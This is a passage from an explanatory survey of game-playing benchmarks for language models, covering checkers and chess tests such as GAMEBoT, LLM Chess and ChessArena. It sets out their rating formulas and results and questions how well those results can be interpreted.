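    0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7
0   . . . . . . . .
1   . . . . w . . .
2   . . . . . . . .
3   . . . . w . w .
4   . . . . . . . .
5   . . . . b . b .
6   . . . . . . . b
7   . . . . . . . .
```

Black has four legal moves. The coordinates give the row and then the column.

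| Black plays | White's reply | What follows | Result for Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,4) to (4,3) | (3,4) must jump it and lands on (5,2) | Black cannot recapture | Loses one piece |
| (5,4) to (4,5) | (3,6) must jump it and lands on (5,4) | Black cannot recapture | Loses one piece |
| (5,6) to (4,5) | (3,4) must jump it and lands on (5,6) | (6,7) jumps over (5,6) and then over (3,6) | Loses one piece, wins two |
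| (5,6) to (4,7) | White has no capture | Play continues | No immediate change |

Black can move either of two pieces to (4,5), but one move wins material and the other loses it. A player can only tell them apart by working out which white piece will capture and where it will land. That takes three plies: Black's move, White's capture, and Black's recapture, if there is one.

Finding the moves that create a king requires looking one ply ahead, and the list of legal moves makes this easier. Black only needs to look for moves that end on row 0 and check that the piece is not already a king.

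Lin and colleagues mark these answers with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed moves and wrong ones. If two moves create a king and a model names one of them and one wrong move, it scores 0.5. The match result runs from −1 (all lost) to 1 (all won).

| Player | Match result | Question about kings | Harder question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Jamba 1.5 Large | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
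| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Random player | −0.01 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Lin and colleagues published scores for only two of the three questions, and they identify the harder of the two inconsistently. Their list of questions has it as the one about moves that lose a piece for nothing, but their discussion of the low scores is about two-for-one shots. Either question requires the model to consider the opponent's reply, and none of the 17 models scored above 0.03 on the harder one.

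Even GPT-4o often missed moves that it could almost read off the list, which is a failure of basic attention to the position. When the answer depended on the opponent's reply, all the models failed almost completely. The prompt's wording may partly explain these uniformly low scores. The prompt calls losing a piece for nothing a "worthless die", which is not a standard term, and explains it with a single example.

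The match results were no better. Only five of the 17 models finished above the random player, and another five rarely produced a valid move. Random play did worse in each of the other seven games. Across all eight games, Lin and colleagues found that models with better marks generally had better results, but Jamba 1.5 Large had the second-best result in checkers with marks close to 0.

Scores for individual steps can understate how well a model plays. In a later Connect Four test, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.87 on the set questions and o1-preview scored 0.85, whereas GPT-4o had scored 0.25 and 0.10 on the two questions in the original tournament. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.18, yet it drew its match with o1-preview 8–8 and beat Gemini 2.0 Pro 7–3. Its reasoning went back and forth, and it often failed to give its answers in the required format.

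Scores can also be too high. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) reports a test in which twelve leading models started from winning endgame positions in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and had to play them out to checkmate against an engine. The models found the correct first move more often than they won, because they still had to find all the later moves.

### Checkers in 2026

The models in GAMEBoT's checkers tournament are now about two years old. *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle, has the newest results, covering 39 models and ten games as of November 2026. Its checkers ratings are based on 9,470 games.

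| Model | Checkers rating | Rank in checkers | Rank in chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1375 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1328 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1319 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1162 | 6 | 26 |
| o3 | 987 | 15 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 919 | 23 | 6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 39 | 30 |

The differences between models are large. Gemini 4 Carbon would be expected to score about 90 percent of the points against o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. But the margins of error of the top three models overlap.

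Models that wrote more did not reliably play better. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each used about 19,200 tokens per turn, but Gemini 3 Flash Preview was rated only 889. GPT-6 Astra came second using about 3,000 tokens per turn.

The weakest of the 39 models is rated 0, and the scale includes no engine or human player for comparison. The ratings also depend only on game results, although checkers is solved and a program could grade individual moves.

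The two columns of ranks show that a model's rank in one board game can be a poor guide to its rank in another. Chess and checkers are both played on an 8×8 board with full information, and both reward lookahead. Yet Claude Opus 5 is sixth in checkers and 26th in chess, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's ranks are almost the reverse. If both games measured one general ability to look ahead, each model's ranks should be closer.

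Familiarity with a particular game may partly explain the results. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* tests whether models can work out a position after ten further steps, in games that include checkers and several altered versions of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was completely right in 95 percent of cases for standard checkers, 80 percent for a version with new goals and 65 percent for one with compulsory jumps. On a small board it managed 15 percent, and on a tiny one it got none right. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B also did far worse on the smaller boards. A smaller board has fewer pieces to follow and should be easier, so the models probably relied on having seen the standard game. However, the test only measures how well models track the board, not how well they choose moves.

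### Sorting the reasons that models give

The fixed questions in GAMEBoT have right and wrong answers, but someone has to design them for each game. *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) tries a more general method. It has models explain each move in their own words and sorts the explanations by type.

Their program uses OpenSpiel, a free library of games from Google DeepMind. OpenSpiel tracks the position and checks the moves, and the model answers each prompt with its reasoning followed by the number of its chosen action. Putting the reasoning first is meant to stop the model from choosing a move and then inventing a justification for it. This is only a partial safeguard, because the network may already have determined the move before the model writes anything.

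The program then looks for certain words in each explanation. "Corner" or "edge" counts as positional reasoning, "opponent" as opponent modelling, "block" or "prevent" as blocking, and "fork" or "threat" as winning logic. Three other types cover rules of thumb, known strategies and random choices.

Cipolina-Kun and colleagues found that the mix of reasons models gave changed from game to game. Llama 3 70B mostly discussed the opponent in Tic-Tac-Toe and board positions in Connect Four. GPT-4 often mentioned blocking in Connect Four, while many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations fit none of the categories. Two small Llama models gave various kinds of reasons early in a game of Tic-Tac-Toe but almost always cited blocking by the end. The researchers take this as evidence that models adapt their reasoning to the game and the stage of play.

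A keyword count cannot support that claim. The sentence "My opponent has no threat, so I take a corner" contains keywords for three types of reasons, and the method does not check whether the opponent really has no threat. Mentions of blocking are also to be expected near the end of a Tic-Tac-Toe game, because by then there is often something to block. The published analysis does not relate the types of reasons to wins or to the quality of moves. That comparison is needed because a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, as LIMO did in TTT-Bench.

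### One average or several scores

A common objection to these suites is that an average over many games hides which ability a model lacks. Duan and colleagues' ratings illustrate this. In matches between six models at five games, Llama 3 70B came first in Breakthrough, Kuhn Poker and Liar's Dice but last in Tic-Tac-Toe, behind the much smaller Mistral 7B. Its average rating placed it second overall and did not reveal its weakness at Tic-Tac-Toe.

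*Schedule, Rank, Profile* reports a similar gap between overall and single-game results. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the next model by 63 Elo points across the ten games, but it finished last of 39 in one of them, about 900 points behind that game's winner.

An average score also depends on which games it includes. Costarelli and colleagues concede that leaving out *Sea Battle* would have changed their conclusions considerably. They suggest three remedies: use a statistical method that gives less weight to outliers, report a score for each of six types of reasoning, or drop the average and study each game separately.

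*Schedule, Rank, Profile* scores models on six skills: search and planning, tactical reasoning, spatial reasoning, reasoning under uncertainty, social reasoning, and language. Fifteen AI researchers who did not help write the paper rated how much each game demands of each skill, from 0 to 5. A model's score for a skill is an average of its results in all the games, with more weight on those that demand more of that skill.

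Suppose a suite has only two games. A model scores 10 points above average in the first, which the raters gave 5 for planning and 0 for language, and 10 points below average in the second, which they gave 1 for planning and 4 for language. Its overall average is 0, but its planning score is (10 × 5 − 10 × 1)/2 = 20 and its language score is (10 × 0 − 10 × 4)/2 = −20.

This method distinguishes some models that have similar overall ratings. When the researchers first compared them, Claude Opus 5 had an overall rating of 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243. Opus 5 scored higher on planning, tactics and spatial reasoning, while Sol scored higher on uncertainty, social reasoning and language.

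Each skill score is also an average over many games, so it can hide a failure just as the overall rating does. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score for all six skills despite its last-place result, because its good results in other games outweigh it. The weights are also the raters' opinions. The raters agreed fairly well with each other, but they skipped games they did not know, and some games had only three ratings.

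A more direct method is to sort positions by the decision they require, as TTT-Bench does with wins, blocks and forks. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) does this for Ludo, a race game with dice, using 480 positions in twelve categories. Each position forces a particular strategic choice, and a program that follows fixed rules supplies the answer. A low score in one category suggests that a model is weak at that kind of decision, but the score is only as reliable as the program's choice of the best move.

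Averages can still help predict performance on similar games. The overall ranking in *GENSTRAT* predicted how well models would do at newly generated games and at six further new games, even after accounting for their general ability. But all of these games are of the same broad kind, and the ranks in checkers and chess suggest that such predictions are much less reliable across different kinds of game.

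## LLM Chess: a random opponent first, then an engine

LLM Chess tests models only on chess. Its records are detailed enough to separate how well a model plays from whether it can follow the harness's instructions long enough to finish a game.

The project began with an exercise in an online course, in which Maxim Saplin, an independent researcher, had two AI agents play chess by calling tools. The exercise stopped the game after three turns. When he raised the limit to 200, the game continued without a winner, so he replaced one agent with a player that moved at random. Saplin's *Can LLMs Play Chess?* describes the results for 13 models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None won a game. GPT-4 Turbo ranked first because it drew 93 percent of its games. Saplin and seven co-authors then developed the test into the paper that Kolasani and colleagues published in December 2025.

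### How the test runs

The model always plays Black, and each of its moves starts a new conversation. It can request the board and the legal moves, but not the earlier moves or its own earlier reasoning, so it must plan from scratch every time. The standard board display uses chess symbols and omits castling rights and en passant.

The model loses if it uses up its ten exchanges or three attempts at a valid reply. Kolasani and colleagues call this failure an instruction-following error. A game is drawn once each side has made 100 moves.

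Each model first plays 30 games against a random player, mainly as a cheap way to find out which models can finish a game. Games with reasoning models are expensive. A game cost about $23 with o1-preview and about $8 with o3 on low effort, but less than two cents with GPT-4.1 mini. A small group of reasoning models then played Komodo Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable skill levels.

### A score that rewards draws

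The main measure is called Win/Loss:

Win/Loss = ½ × (wins − losses) / games + 0.5

This is the same as giving half a point for a draw, so a model that draws all its games scores 50 percent.

The formula produces some odd rankings. GPT-4 32K, a version of GPT-4 that accepts longer prompts, won none of its 33 games, drawing 32 and losing one, yet it scored 48.5 percent (½ × (0 − 1)/33 + 0.5). DeepSeek-R1 scored only 32.3 percent, although it won 7 of its 31 games, drew 6 and lost 18. All 18 losses were due to instruction-following errors.

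A score near 50 percent is also no sign of skill here, because a second random player would get about the same.

### Grading individual moves

To grade each move, Kolasani and colleagues compared Stockfish's evaluations of the position before and after it. They did not compare the centipawns directly, because losing a pawn matters more in an equal position than when one side is a queen ahead. A formula from Lichess converts the evaluation, c centipawns from the model's point of view, into an estimated chance of winning:

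Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c)) − 1)

In an equal position, c is 0 and Win% is 50. Suppose the model then makes a move that lowers its evaluation by 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight. Now c is −300, the power of e is about 3.02, and the fraction is 2/4.02, or 0.498. Win% is 50 + 50 × (0.498 − 1), which is about 25, a drop of 25 points. A drop of at least 10 points counts as an inaccuracy, at least 20 as a mistake and at least 30 as a blunder.

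| Centipawns before | Centipawns after | Win% before | Win% after | Drop | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 50.0 | 40.9 | 9.1 | None |
| 0 | −300 | 50.0 | 24.9 | 25.1 | Mistake |
| 0 | −500 | 50.0 | 13.7 | 36.3 | Blunder |
| +1000 | +500 | 97.5 | 86.3 | 11.2 | Inaccuracy |
| −500 | −1000 | 13.7 | 2.5 | 11.2 | Inaccuracy |

The last three rows all show a loss of 500 centipawns, about a rook, but only the loss from an equal position counts as a blunder. No move counts as a blunder if the model's chance of winning is already below 30 percent. Kolasani and colleagues value any forced checkmate at 1,000 centipawns, so missing one counts as only an inaccuracy if the model stays a rook ahead.

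LLM Chess reports these rates for three models in games against the random player. The figures are percentages of the model's moves, and "best" means the model chose the move Stockfish ranked first.

| Model | Blunders | Mistakes | Inaccuracies | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (non-reasoning) | 31.3 | 8.7 | 13.4 | 4.1 |
| o4-mini (low effort) | 11.2 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 10.8 |
| o4-mini (medium effort) | 4.2 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 19.5 |

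GPT-4.1 mini found the best move about as often as a random choice among 25 legal moves would. It blundered on nearly a third of its moves, which was possible only because the random player's own blunders kept letting it recover.

### Results against the random player

Kolasani and colleagues report that reasoning models won 45.4 percent of their games on average, while non-reasoning models won 0.7 percent. Instruction-following errors ended 24.4 percent of the reasoning models' games and 71.9 percent of the non-reasoning models' games. Every model that scored above 50 percent was a reasoning model.

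The averages match the paper's detailed results only if they include most or all of the 35 models that lost every game through instruction-following errors. Most of those models were small or old, such as Llama 2 7B and several versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gap remains without them. Among the other 44 models, which all scored something, these errors ended about 9 percent of games for the 15 reasoning models and about 41 percent for the 29 non-reasoning models.

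The table shows how seven models' games ended, in percent. It uses the larger samples that Kolasani and colleagues collected for some models. The third column includes checkmates by either side. The other draws are mostly stalemates and positions where neither side has enough pieces left to win.

| Model | Games | Checkmate | Instruction error | Draw at move limit | Other draw | Win/Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
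| o3 (medium) | 48 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| o4-mini (low) | 74 | 45 | 0 | 28 | 27 | 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 33 | 36 | 30 | 9 | 24 | 53 |
| GPT-4 32K | 33 | 3 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 48 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 59 | 15 | 0 | 83 | 2 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 23 | 58 | 6 | 13 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 | 1 | 96 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Only o3 on medium effort won every game. In the first 30, it needed about 20 moves per game on average.

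GPT-4o followed the instructions in all 59 of its games but played badly, with one win and eight losses by checkmate against an opponent that moved at random. Saplin noticed that even the non-reasoning models that occasionally won usually had fewer or weaker pieces than the random player.

Some reasoning models also had trouble turning an advantage into a win. On low effort, o4-mini lost only one of its 74 games but drew more than half. Eighteen percent of its games ended in stalemate, a draw that occurs when the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. Stalemate is a typical accident for a player who is far ahead. Avoiding it takes very little lookahead, because the player only needs to check whether the opponent will have a legal reply.

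### Fitting a rating to the engine games

The o3 model on low effort played 197 games against Komodo Dragon, more than any other model. It scored 122.5 points, which corresponds to an Elo rating of about 723 when the engine's ratings are held fixed. Kolasani and colleagues added 35 rating points, raising this to 758, because the model always played Black, which is a slight disadvantage.

The fourth column below gives the score that the formula predicts at 723. The last column shows the rating that o3 would have received from that level alone, including the 35 points.

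| Engine level | Engine rating | Actual score (%) | Predicted score (%) | Rating from this level alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 81.8 | 94 | 546 |
| 2 | 375 | 72.7 | 88 | 580 |
| 3 | 500 | 75.8 | 78 | 733 |
| 4 | 625 | 68.2 | 64 | 792 |
| 5 | 750 | 71.9 | 46 | 948 |
| 10 | 1375 | 3.0 | 2 | 808 |

The margin of error depends on how much each game reveals. If E is the expected score in a game, that game contributes E × (1 − E) to a total. The contribution is largest, at 0.25, when the players are equally strong. At level 10, o3's expected score was only 0.02, so each of those games contributed about 0.02. The total over all 197 games is about 27.3, and the margin at 95 percent confidence is

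1.96 × 400 / (ln 10 × √27.3) ≈ 65

The Elo formula therefore gives o3 a rating of 758 plus or minus 65, but the formula doesn't describe the results very well. According to the formula, o3's score should have fallen from 94 percent at level 1 to 46 percent at level 5, but it fell only from 82 to 72 percent. Level 1 alone would have given it a rating of 546 and level 5 alone a rating of 948. One possible reason is that the engine's lower levels are closer together in strength than their nominal ratings, which Kolasani and colleagues call estimates. Whatever the reason, o3's rating depends on which levels it played, and the calculated margin does not include this uncertainty.

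None of the other rated models reached the chess.com average of 611. Grok 3 Mini on high effort, for example, scored 52 percent at level 1 and 25 percent at level 5.

The paper's highest-rated model may not be its best player, because o3 on medium effort received no rating. It had a perfect record against the random player but played only 11 games against the engine, all at level 10, and two of those timed out despite a one-hour limit.

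Timeouts also complicate the results for o4-mini on high effort, which exceeded the usual ten-minute limit in 6 of its 33 games at level 1. Kolasani and colleagues write that timeouts against the engine counted as losses, but their results table lists only 27 games for this model and level, which suggests that they left the timeouts out. Counting the six timeouts as losses would lower the model's score from 61 to 50 percent.

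### More thinking, and more models

OpenAI's reasoning models have adjustable effort settings, and the same model got clearly better results when it reasoned longer.

| Model and effort | Tokens per move | Win/Loss against random player (%) | Win/Loss against engine level 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low | 680 | 70.9 | 30.3 |
| o4-mini, medium | 2,156 | 84.3 | 53.8 |
| o4-mini, high | 5,695 | 96.1 | 61.1 |
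| o3-mini, low | 670 | 37.5 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium | 2,338 | 67.0 | 39.5 |
| o3-mini, high | – | – | 67.7 |

Across models, writing more tokens per move does not reliably mean better play. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 4,600 tokens per move, more than twice as many as o3 on low effort, and scored 32 percent against the random player. QwQ-32B wrote about 8,200 and scored 0, because it lost every game through instruction-following errors. The same model correctly answered 92 percent of the ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe questions in TTT-Bench.

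Saplin also prompted non-reasoning models to think first by shortlisting moves, considering the opponent's replies and then ranking the moves again. The models wrote more, but this did not improve their results either.

Kolasani and colleagues also tested whether several copies of a model play better than one. Three or five copies of o4-mini on low effort each suggested a reply, and o4-mini on medium effort combined the suggestions. Against level 1 of the engine, the group of three did slightly better than o4-mini on medium effort alone, and the group of five did slightly worse. Extra suggestions apparently helped less than extra thinking by one model.

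### Chess and programming

If chess draws on a general ability to reason, models that do better on other hard problems should also play better chess. Kolasani and colleagues compared the models' Elo ratings with their scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. The correlation was 0.69, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The researchers take this as a sign that models use reasoning abilities in LLM Chess.

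This is weak evidence. The p-value was 0.089, so if the two scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear about 9 percent of the time, which is above the usual threshold of 5 percent. Judging by the figures, the sample was only seven models, and at least five of those must be versions of o3-mini or o4-mini at different effort settings. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect that both chess and programming benefit from longer thinking.

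### What the prompt changes

Kolasani and colleagues tested two models, both set to low effort, on variations of the standard set-up, with 30 games per version against the random player. The table gives the models' Win/Loss scores in percent.

| Set-up | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
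| Both in the prompt | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board drawn in letters | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| Board in FEN | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Board in FEN, no legal moves available | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Earlier moves included | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Model plays White | 78.3 | 83.3 |

With samples this small, a difference of less than about 10 points could easily be due to chance, but some differences were larger. When the harness showed the board in FEN instead of chess symbols, o4-mini's score rose by almost 22 points, although Grok 3 Mini's barely changed. Both formats gave the same position, apart from details such as castling rights, so some of o4-mini's failures in the standard test were failures to read the board or handle the commands.

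Both models apparently benefited from being able to ask for the legal moves, and Grok 3 Mini depended on this heavily. In an appendix that compares two versions using FEN, removing the option lowered o4-mini's score from 95.0 to 86.7 and Grok 3 Mini's from 63.3 to 36.7. The main text of the paper says that o4-mini improved by more than 10 points without the option, and suggests that some models may do better without this help, but that comparison is misleading because the harness also switched to FEN.

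Adding the earlier moves cut o4-mini's blunder rate from 11.2 to 1.6 percent but raised its score by only about 3 points. Grok 3 Mini's blunder rate fell less, from 9.1 to 3.5 percent, yet its score rose by 13 points. Avoiding blunders is enough to get far ahead of a random player, but winning also requires a checkmate, and o4-mini often failed to deliver one, as the stalemates show.

### Bad chess or failure to follow instructions?

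Kolasani and colleagues conclude that the best models could not generalise their strong reasoning to chess. They contrast o3's rating of 758 with the performance of o1, which solved 74 percent of the problems in the AIME mathematics competition at the first attempt and ranked in the 89th percentile on the programming site Codeforces. But o1 never played the engine, so the comparison is between two different models, and o3 was rated on its lowest effort setting.

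A bigger problem is that many of the losses had little to do with chess. For every thousand moves, models gave about 123 replies that the harness could not interpret as any command, compared with 75 illegal moves. Saplin designed the test partly to catch such errors, and describes chess as "merely a tool" for measuring both reasoning and instruction following. A low Win/Loss score is therefore hard to interpret, because it can come from a failure of either kind.

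One experiment separates chess skill from the ability to follow instructions. Kolasani and colleagues grouped DeepSeek-R1 with two copies of GPT-4.1 mini, which plays chess poorly but follows instructions better, and had another GPT-4.1 model combine their replies. DeepSeek-R1 alone had scored 32 percent against the random player, while the group scored 63 percent and finished every game properly. The same arrangement raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 42 to 79 percent. The groups they tested with only non-reasoning models won no games, so the better moves must have come mainly from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose low individual scores did not reflect how well they could play.

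Illegal moves are harder to interpret. They may look like carelessness with instructions, since the models could request a list of legal moves. But Saplin found a game in which a model lasted until move 74 and then could not choose a valid move from a short list. He suspects that the correct codes were rare in its training text and that it wrote a similar-looking, familiar one instead, which would be pattern matching in a very literal form.

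However, instruction-following errors cannot explain all the poor results. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made almost no such errors and still failed to beat a random player. On low and medium effort, o4-mini also made almost none, but it scored only 30 and 54 percent against the engine's weakest level. The conclusion that these models play chess badly is therefore sound, although the standard board format may have made o4-mini look worse than it was. Nobody has published games against the engine in which o4-mini received the board in FEN.

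### The leaderboard in 2026

The conclusion was already out of date when the paper appeared. In a September 2025 update to his article, Saplin wrote that GPT-5, which is not in the paper, could beat an average chess.com player.

The public *LLM Chess Leaderboard* has continued to add models. It now calculates each Elo rating from a model's combined games against the random player and the engine, so it can also rate models that have never played the engine. It also reports game duration, the share of the maximum length that a model's games reach before an instruction-following error interrupts them. A model whose games break off at ply 100 of 200 on average has a duration of 50 percent, and one that finishes all its games properly has 100 percent. Readers can use this to tell a weak player from a model that cannot follow the instructions.

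On April 25, 2026, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as the new leader with a rating of 1511. The previous leader, GPT-5 on medium effort, had 1087, so Gemini 3.1 Pro would be expected to score about 92 percent against it. By May 27, Doroshenko ranked GPT-5.5 on medium effort first with 1532. Its 21-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is too small to show that it was the better player, but both models were far stronger than those in the paper. At 758, o3 on low effort would be expected to score only about 1 percent against either.

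A rating of 1532 is close to that of the engine's level 11, one level above the hardest that Kolasani and colleagues used. This rating applies only to the chess.com scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 2037 on a separate list, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*. The improvement shows that the weak play of early 2025 was not a permanent limit of language models, but not whether the newer models reason better or have just learned more chess in training.

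## ChessArena: four ways of playing chess

In LLM Chess, a model could score badly because it played weak chess or because it mishandled the harness's commands. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the abilities involved. Models play one another under several sets of conditions and are then tested on three smaller tasks. The paper also directly addresses whether language models reason strategically or mainly recognise patterns. It first appeared in September 2025 and was published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. The models tested date from 2025 and include OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking.

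### What each mode gives and withholds

| Mode | What the model receives | What it may write | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | The position in FEN | Only the move | Non-reasoning models |
| Blitz | The position in FEN | Some working, then the move | Non-reasoning models |
| Standard | The position in FEN | Long working, then the move | Reasoning models |
| Blindfold | The moves so far, as a conversation | Working, then the move | Both |

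The modes limit how much a model may write, though most of their names come from the time limits of human chess. Blitz and Standard use the same prompt and differ only in the type of model that plays. In every mode, the harness can include or omit the list of legal moves.

Comparing Bullet with Blitz shows how writing out its reasoning affects a model's play. Removing the list of legal moves tests whether the model can work them out from the position. Blindfold also tests memory, because the model has to reconstruct the board from a conversation that may last more than a hundred turns.

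### A rating after every game

ChessArena uses Glicko-1, an older version of Glicko-2 without volatility. After each game, a player with rating r and deviation RD gets a new rating:

new rating = r + q × g × (s − E) / (1/RD² + 1/d²)

Here, s is the result (1, 0.5 or 0), E is the expected score and q is a constant of about 0.00576. The factor g is close to 1 and shrinks when the opponent's rating is uncertain. The term 1/d² equals q² × g² × E × (1 − E) and measures how much information the game provides about the player's rating.

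Suppose a model rated 1500 beats an opponent also rated 1500, with a deviation of 50. If the model's deviation is 200, its rating rises by 86 points and its deviation falls to 174. If its deviation is 50, its rating rises by only 7 points.

The program picks opponents that are close in strength and have well-established ratings, because those games are the most informative. It keeps every rating deviation at 50 or above, so every rating has a margin of error of at least 98 points either way, even for GPT-4.1, which played 182 games in Blitz with the list.

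### Maia-1100 and the random player

The table shows ten of the 37 entries on the full leaderboard. A model has a separate entry for each mode, with and without the list.

| Player | Mode | Legal moves listed | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-1100 | – | No | 2220 | 2058–2382 | 44 |
| o3 | Standard | No | 1948 | 1793–2101 | 28 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Standard | Yes | 1830 | 1729–1929 | 60 |
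| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Standard | Yes | 1819 | 1659–1979 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | Blitz | Yes | 1686 | 1588–1784 | 182 |
| Random player | – | Yes | 1524 | 1425–1621 | 284 |
| Qwen3-235B | Blitz | Yes | 1483 | 1385–1581 | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Bullet | Yes | 1382 | 1224–1540 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | Blitz | Yes | 1335 | 1205–1463 | 32 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | Blitz | Yes | 1009 | 800–1218 | 30 |

Liu and colleagues report that 13 models played over 800 games, and that no model beat Maia-1100 and some lost to random play. The number of games is unclear because the leaderboard entries add up to 983, while a chart of how games ended covers 1,218.

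Maia-1100, the network that imitates weak amateurs, won all 44 of its games, but it faced only seven models, for four or eight games each. o3 lost all eight of its games. A player with a one-in-four chance of winning each game would still lose eight in a row about 10 percent of the time, so the result shows that Maia was stronger but not by how much. Its rating of 2220 doesn't show the margin either, because Maia never dropped a point. That rating is also unrelated to human ratings; *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* fixes the same network at 1628. The result is dated, too. In November 2026, that list had Gemini 4 Carbon about 600 points above Maia-1100 and o3 about 300 below.

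The losses to the random player have less to do with chess skill than they seem to, because 87 of its 91 wins were forfeits, in which the opponent failed to produce a legal move even after five retries. The other four were checkmates. Thirteen of the 35 language-model entries are rated below the random player, but only Seed-Coder-8B's rating range lies entirely below the random player's.

Across all games, 31 percent ended in a forfeit and 25 percent in checkmate. The exact split is uncertain because the table of lost games lists 339 checkmates, but the chart implies about 307. Some forfeits are probably in the wrong column.

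Even o3, the best language model, depended on the retries. The harness could not extract a move from 51 percent of o3's replies in Standard mode, so o3 would probably have ranked lower with a stricter harness.

### Three smaller tests

The test of basic understanding has 200 questions. Each gives a position in FEN and names a square, and the model must identify the piece there and list its legal moves. If the square is empty or holds an opponent's piece, the correct list is empty. The model receives three scores. The first is the share of squares it identifies correctly, the second is precision, the share of its listed moves that are legal, and the third is recall, the share of the legal moves that it lists. For example, at the start of a game, the white knight on g1 can go to f3 or h3. A model that answers f3, h3 and e2 has a recall of 100 percent but a precision of 67 percent.

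The move selection test has 1,000 positions from ChessArena games, and the model chooses one move in each. The main scores are the share of moves that are legal and the share that are among Stockfish's top choices, apparently its top three.

The puzzle test uses 1,008 puzzles from Lichess, spread evenly over seven difficulty bands. Solving a puzzle usually takes several correct moves in a row.

The table gives percentages. The models played in Standard mode if they were reasoning models and in Blitz if they were not.

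| Player | Squares identified | Precision | Legal moves, no list | Top moves, with list | Puzzles solved, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 58.7 | 55.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 100 | 99.9 | 90.7 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 98.5 | 85.5 | 37.6 | 14.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 99.2 | 82.5 | 32.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0 | 89.3 | 71.6 | 25.9 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.5 | 50.7 | 64.2 | 24.9 | 9.1 |
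| Qwen3-8B | 36.0 | 14.1 | 9.8 | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| Random player | – | – | – | 14.8 | 0.7 |

Seed-Coder-8B did worst at the other two tasks. It made legal moves only 4.5 percent of the time without a list of legal moves, and it solved 0.4 percent of the puzzles with one. Maia-1100, which needs no list, chose a top move 78.3 percent of the time and solved 74.6 percent of the puzzles.

o3 nearly matched Maia on the easiest puzzles, solving 97.9 percent to Maia's 98.6 percent. On puzzles rated 2200 to 2600, o3 solved 10.5 percent and Maia solved 51.0 percent.

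With the list, every language model except o3 solved fewer than 15 percent of the puzzles. Liu and colleagues report this result without limiting it to that condition, but without the list, GPT-4.1's score rose from 7.2 to 15.9 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 14.0 to 19.9 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figures are identical in every band with and without the list, which looks like a copying error.

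Puzzles have remained hard for some newer models. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested nine mostly inexpensive models on 559 different Lichess puzzles, with the legal moves listed. The best, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 55 percent, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 32 percent.

### Where play breaks down

The smallest models fail at reading the board. Qwen3-8B identified barely a third of the squares. Even when given the legal moves, it chose a top move slightly less often than the random player.

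The reasoning models failed at a later step, when they had to find a legal move on the whole board. They answered questions about a single piece almost perfectly. DeepSeek-R1 had 99 percent precision on those questions, but without a list of legal moves, 17.5 percent of its replies contained none. Liu and colleagues explain that a player has to consider every piece, so small errors accumulate.

When given the list, the reasoning models made legal moves at least 99 percent of the time, but most of their moves were not good. o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the board about equally well, so the large gap between them in the other two tests probably comes from how they choose moves.

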